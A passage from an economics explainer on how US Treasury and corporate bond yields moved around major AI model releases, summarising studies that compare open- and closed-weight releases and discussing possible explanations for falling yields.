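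### What happens to bonds when a new model appears

A more direct test is to see how interest rates move when investors get news about AI. If Chow and colleagues are right, rates should rise when a new model shows faster progress than investors expected.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies the yields on American government bonds, the annual return buyers earn, around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading developers released major models. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

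In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The second reading is hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the annual probability would have fallen by about 2.9 points, so it must have started at 2.9 percent or more. That implies a chance of at least almost 60 percent over 30 years, which few investors can have believed when ChatGPT appeared. News between releases could have offset some of the fall, but the simple model is more likely to be missing something.

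Bond yields could fall for three reasons even if investors expect faster growth. The gains from AI may go mainly to shareholders, while holders of safe bonds expect to consume less. Wealthy shareholders may save much of their gains in bonds. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Kung and Paron helped develop this last explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

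The result also depends on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds more open-weight models to an earlier version of that study, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The rise is less robust than the fall.

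Björkegren finds similar movements in corporate bonds, which makes an explanation based only on government finances less likely. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he finds no clear difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back. If further research confirms the difference between open and closed models, investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how soon it will transform the economy. But both studies cover only about three years, and other news could have moved yields around the same dates.
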